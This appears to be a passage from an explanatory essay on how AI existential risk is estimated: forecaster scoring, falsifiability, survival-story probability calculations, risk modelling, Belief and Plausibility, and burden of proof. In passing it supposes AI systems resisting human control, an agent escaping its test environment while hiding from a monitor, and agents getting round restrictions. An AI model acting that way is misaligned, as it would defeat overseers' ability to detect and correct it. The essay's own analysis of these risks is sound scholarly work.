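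Without past cases or a theory to rely on, forecasters can still appeal to their record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that this record can't justify their estimates either. Forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. They forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. G is therefore wrong in only 1% of cases, and by at most one percentage point.

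The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. G's average score is worse than F's by about 0.0000003. It would take around a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would still take about a hundred million.

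These numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events, which adds a lot of noise. If they answered the same questions, most of the noise would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, so a tournament limited to such questions could expose G with far fewer. It is even easier to catch someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one in a million, because about three of them should have happened if the forecasts were right.

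Narayanan and Kapoor overstate their case when they say that no one can detect when forecasters overestimate rare events. But part of their objection still holds, because skill at predicting rare floods or bank failures may not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out biases that would make the estimates too low, because they think people who call for restrictions have to defend their numbers. Those biases matter just as much for judging the risk itself,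 since people who earn a living from AI, for example, have an interest in believing that it is safe.

### Having to choose anyway

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies with the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned of the danger had no large statistical trials to support their warnings either. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts, because doing nothing may also be the wrong choice.

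A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds that the uncertainty also applies to their own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could know this.

Another commenter argues that estimates on both sides lack a clear baseline. Forecasters can estimate asteroid risk by assuming that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but they can't make an equivalent assumption for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Two people who both estimate a 10% risk may therefore be assuming very different precautions, and neither figure shows how much a particular policy would help.

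### Whether extinction claims can be falsified

Some critics argue that claims of AI extinction risk are unscientific. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen asked those who warn of extinction what their testable hypothesis is and what would falsify it.

Some versions of the claim that AI will cause human extinction are unfalsifiable. Nobody can ever refute "AI will one day kill everyone", because it has no deadline. A deadline of 2100 would make it refutable, but most people who warn of extinction give only a probability. If one person puts the risk by 2100 at 10% and another at 0.1%, survival until then would multiply the odds in favour of the first estimate by only about 0.90 (0.9/0.999). A single year of survival is even weaker evidence, because a risk of 10% a decade is about 1% a year, and even someone who believes in that risk expects any given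 year to pass safely.

The claim that there is no risk is no easier to test. Extinction would refute it, but nobody would survive to observe the result. Short of that, its defenders can attribute every failure to a fault that developers will fix, just as people who expect disaster can dismiss every safe system as too weak to count. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* challenges philosophers who confidently dismiss AI risk to say whether they are sure it is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't. The essay argues that both positions are unreasonable.

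Both sides can make their views more testable by predicting nearer events. People who expect capable agents to get round their restrictions should predict incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which should have reduced some of the other side's confidence that the restrictions would hold. Such predictions don't test whether disruption would lead to extinction, so a sceptic can still reasonably ask for evidence about that step.

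### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the demand for evidence around and ask sceptics how humanity will survive. They describe four ways and raise a difficulty for each:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. But AI has improved quickly, and a great deal of money and talent is going into it.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. But every country would have to take part, and each would gain by breaking the ban.
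- Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. But they may compete with people for resources and resist human control.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But they would have to keep succeeding as the systems grew more powerful.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To get the probability, one multiplies the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed, and so on. For example, someone who has most faith in alignment might give the four stories chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. The chance of destruction is then

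0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 21.6%.

If each story has a 50% chance of being true, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. It falls to one in 10,000 if each story has a 90% chance, and rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance. These results aren't comparable with the tournament's, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and also count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction.

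They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75% to bring the risk down to 5%. They consider this a strong commitment, but an optimist could accept it fairly easily. The calculation is more useful for showing optimists what they have to defend than for proving them wrong.

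In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc disputes one of the inputs. States have conflicting goals and seek power, but this alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity, and Svarc argues that the same is true of AI systems. In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states keep the peace partly by deterring rivals of comparable strength. People may have no way to deter an AI far more powerful than they are.

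### How the layers depend on each other

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid whether or not the four layers of protection are independent, and Grossi accepts this method in *What are the odds?* (2025). He objects to assigning every layer a probability of 50% for lack of better information, because this ignores how the layers are connected.

Grossi's main example is that the best tool for overseeing a powerful AI may be another AI, which people can trust only if alignment has worked. If half of the chance that oversight succeeds comes from such methods, a failure of alignment lowers that chance from 50% to 25%, and the chance of destruction becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. A research ban is also a crude form of oversight, and including it raises his estimate to 10.4%.

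Connections between layers can matter far more than this. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy to make safe, in which case each of four layers fails 10% of the time, or hard, in which case each fails 90% of the time. Each layer then fails half the time on average, but all four fail together in about 33% of cases, over five times the 6.25% for four independent layers.

Safety layers can also undermine each other. In a scenario from Grossi, a serious accident prompts governments to cut off funding for AI research, but a powerful system emerges anyway. The failed ban has left people with outdated control methods, so oversight is less likely to work.

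Survival stories missing from the list would lower the estimated risk. Adding a single catch-all story with a 50% chance reduces the starting figure of 6.25% to about 3.1%. If the catch-all contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the figure falls to 0.4%. Someone who knows nothing and starts from 50% everywhere can therefore arrive at anything from 0.4% to 10.4%, depending on how they divide up the possibilities.

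In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), Dung warns that estimates based on survival stories may overestimate the risk by missing ways to survive. One example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, in which the aligned ones restrain the others. Older methods multiply the probabilities of the assumptions needed for disaster, so they may underestimate the risk by missing other ways disaster could happen. Dung suggests using the older methods for a lower bound and survival stories for an upper bound.

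Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away. This works for parties because people have been to many of them, but nobody has yet lived alongside a superintelligent AI. The result is an upper bound only if the estimates for the four listed stories are right.

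### Modelling each route to harm

Analysts could model particular routes to harm in detail instead of dividing the question into four broad parts. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues proposed such modelling in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (December 2025). An analyst first writes a scenario tracing the causes that lead from a source of danger to a harm, then estimates how likely and how severe the steps are. The storylines used for ice sheets include the scenario but not the estimates.

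The estimates have to allow for links between the steps. For example, an AI agent skilled enough to break out of its test environment may also be good at hiding from a monitor.

Touzet and colleagues find that AI companies mostly publish scores for their models' capabilities. A risk model needs such scores as inputs, but they don't show who would use a capability, against what target, or how much harm would follow. Under one proposal, developers would have to build full risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

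An explicit model can help people who disagree reach agreement. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a decades-long dispute among oil companies, fishermen and environmental groups over old oil platforms off California. After analysts introduced a model, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. But those organisations knew what the platforms were and could list the options for dealing with them.

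*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that, for AI, even the list of scenarios is in dispute. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) acknowledges that current assessments still depend on the assessor's subjective judgement. Detailed modelling breaks one large guess into smaller ones, some of which researchers can test. But like the accident trees Weinberg criticised, it leaves out any route to disaster that nobody has thought of.

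### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability also hides how much the person giving it doesn't know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends separating the evidence for a catastrophe from the evidence against it.

The brief introduces the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief in rolling a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6 because at least one side has a star. The Plausibility of a star, meaning whatever the evidence against it leaves open, is 4/6 because at least two sides are blank. The gap between the two comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you've seen has a star.

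Lohn writes an opinion as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, the result of combining their opinions depends on how much of the remaining 85% and 80% is certainty of no catastrophe and how much is ignorance.

If the two experts meant ignorance, their opinions are (0.15, 0, 0.85) and (0.20, 0, 0.80). The combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.32. Its Plausibility is 1, because neither expert offered evidence against it.

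If they meant certainty that no catastrophe will happen, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict between them, and there are two common ways to handle it:

| Rule | Treatment of the conflict | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yager's | Counts it as ignorance | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Dempster's | Discards it and scales up the rest | 0.04 | 0.04 |

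Dempster's rule gives a lower figure than either expert did. Its result matches a Bayesian calculation that starts from even odds, where an opinion of 15% or 20% counts as evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had started from a prior of 10%, their opinions would count as evidence for catastrophe, and combining them would give about 28%.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Their main benefit is showing more clearly what people disagree about. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, while a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that the two groups could have had exactly the same Belief in a catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know, but nobody had asked them the questions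 that would have settled this.

This way of describing uncertainty suits unmodelled risks, because a danger that a model can't represent keeps a high Plausibility. But any claim nobody has investigated also has high Plausibility, so a policymaker can't act on that number alone.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development unless advocates can justify their estimates of the risk. Supporters of regulation often want developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it. Axios illustrates this view by imagining Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of catastrophe. Few people would think the passengers had to prove the danger.

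Who bears the burden of proof could decide whether AI development goes ahead, because both sides may be unable to meet it. If Kovarik and colleagues are right, nobody can formally prove the danger, so a government that required formal proof would allow AI development even if it were deadly. Requiring developers to prove that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million would block even safe development, because they can't run enough tests to show it.

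Touzet and colleagues report that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. AI developers can't yet give such guarantees, because training produces systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify.

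Governments could also demand less evidence for cheaper measures. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of extinction and cost 1% of the value that extinction would destroy. It would be worth its cost if the risk were above 2%. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, so the measure would be worth its cost only by the experts' estimate. If it cost a tenth as much, the threshold would be 0.2%, and it would be worth its cost by both estimates.

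This calculation depends on how much value extinction would destroy. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if people count every life that might ever exist, the loss is so large that even a tiny probability would justify almost any measure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, but that reply relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

Some people prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader, who said that uncertainty means the risk could be high as well as low, would also require the policies to help if the risk is high. For example, a rule requiring companies to report incidents might easily meet the first requirement but do little to prevent a catastrophe.
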